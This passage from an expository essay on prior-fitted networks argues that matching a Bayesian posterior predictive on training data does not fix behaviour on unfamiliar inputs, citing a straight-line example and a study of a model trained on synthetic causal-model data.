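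None of these methods could map the prior's support, the set of hypotheses with nonzero probability. The questioner chooses which hypotheses to consider, for example coins with a fixed bias, and the answers give weights only to those. A hypothesis with a probability of one in a million would also almost certainly never appear in 1,200 answers, so they could not distinguish it from one with a probability of zero.

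### Two networks that agree on everything familiar

The third step of the argument is well supported. The earlier straight-line prior can illustrate it if the generator draws every input between −1 and 1. Network A computes the exact PPD for straight lines at any input. Network B does the same after replacing any input above 1 with 1 and any input below −1 with −1.

The two networks give identical outputs for every context and query that the generator can produce, so they have the same training loss, calibration and results on every coherence test that uses such data. But if the context points clearly to a slope of 0.7, network A predicts about 7 at $x = 10$, and network B predicts about 0.7.

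Network B also computes an exact PPD, but for a prior of lines that flatten beyond −1 and 1. This prior generates the same training data as the original. Proving that a network does exact Bayesian inference on everything it was trained on therefore wouldn't establish what it does elsewhere. One labelled point near $x = 10$ would easily distinguish the networks, but it would have to come from outside the training data.

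This shows only what is possible. Training doesn't produce a random network from all those that fit the data, and in the regression experiments described earlier, sufficiently varied training led to general methods that worked on new tasks. That justifies some confidence, so "no grounds" in the argument's conclusion is too strong. But the confidence comes from evidence about how such networks generalise, which a high score on familiar tasks can't provide.

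### Where the comparison with PFNs breaks down

A PFN's training has a clear target because every dataset comes from a task drawn from the prior. The support of a language model's prior is partly undefined as well as unknown, because the text it is trained on has no marked tasks. A web page might contain a recipe, an argument about it and an advertisement, and two people could divide it into tasks quite differently.

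Developers also usually train language models further to follow instructions or earn rewards. The goal of this training is no longer only to predict text, so the finished model need not approximate the PPD of any prior over texts. Falck and colleagues suggest this may be why GPT-3 did better on their coin test than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4.

A user can also describe a task to a language model in words, whereas a standard PFN has to infer the task from the rows. If the user writes that a curve flattens beyond 1, the model may use this even if it has seen no such curve. Its training text is so broad that many tasks that seem new to the user may not be new to the model. Both factors make failure on an unfamiliar task less likely than the comparison with a narrow PFN suggests, but the user still can't determine from either which tasks are safe.

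Knowing the prior wouldn't settle that either. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a language model with a fully specified prior on 150 billion tokens from randomly generated SCMs that run through time. The training data contained no real text, though they chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting model handled natural language. Given a million bytes of Wikipedia as context, the model needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits to encode each further byte, depending on the language, compared with 8 bits for random guessing.

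Noise in the generator gives every finite text a positive probability, so the PPD exists for any prompt. That doesn't put English in the prior's support, just as adding noise to a prior over straight lines doesn't put a sine wave in its support. The model still learned a good deal of English from its context.

The model also partly predicted which whole numbers are prime, using 0.28 bits per number, compared with 0.37 for a predictor based only on how common primes are. On the binary digits of π, which also follow a fixed rule, it did no better than chance after a million digits. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich had the full specification of the prior, but they still had to run the model to find out how it would do on these sequences.
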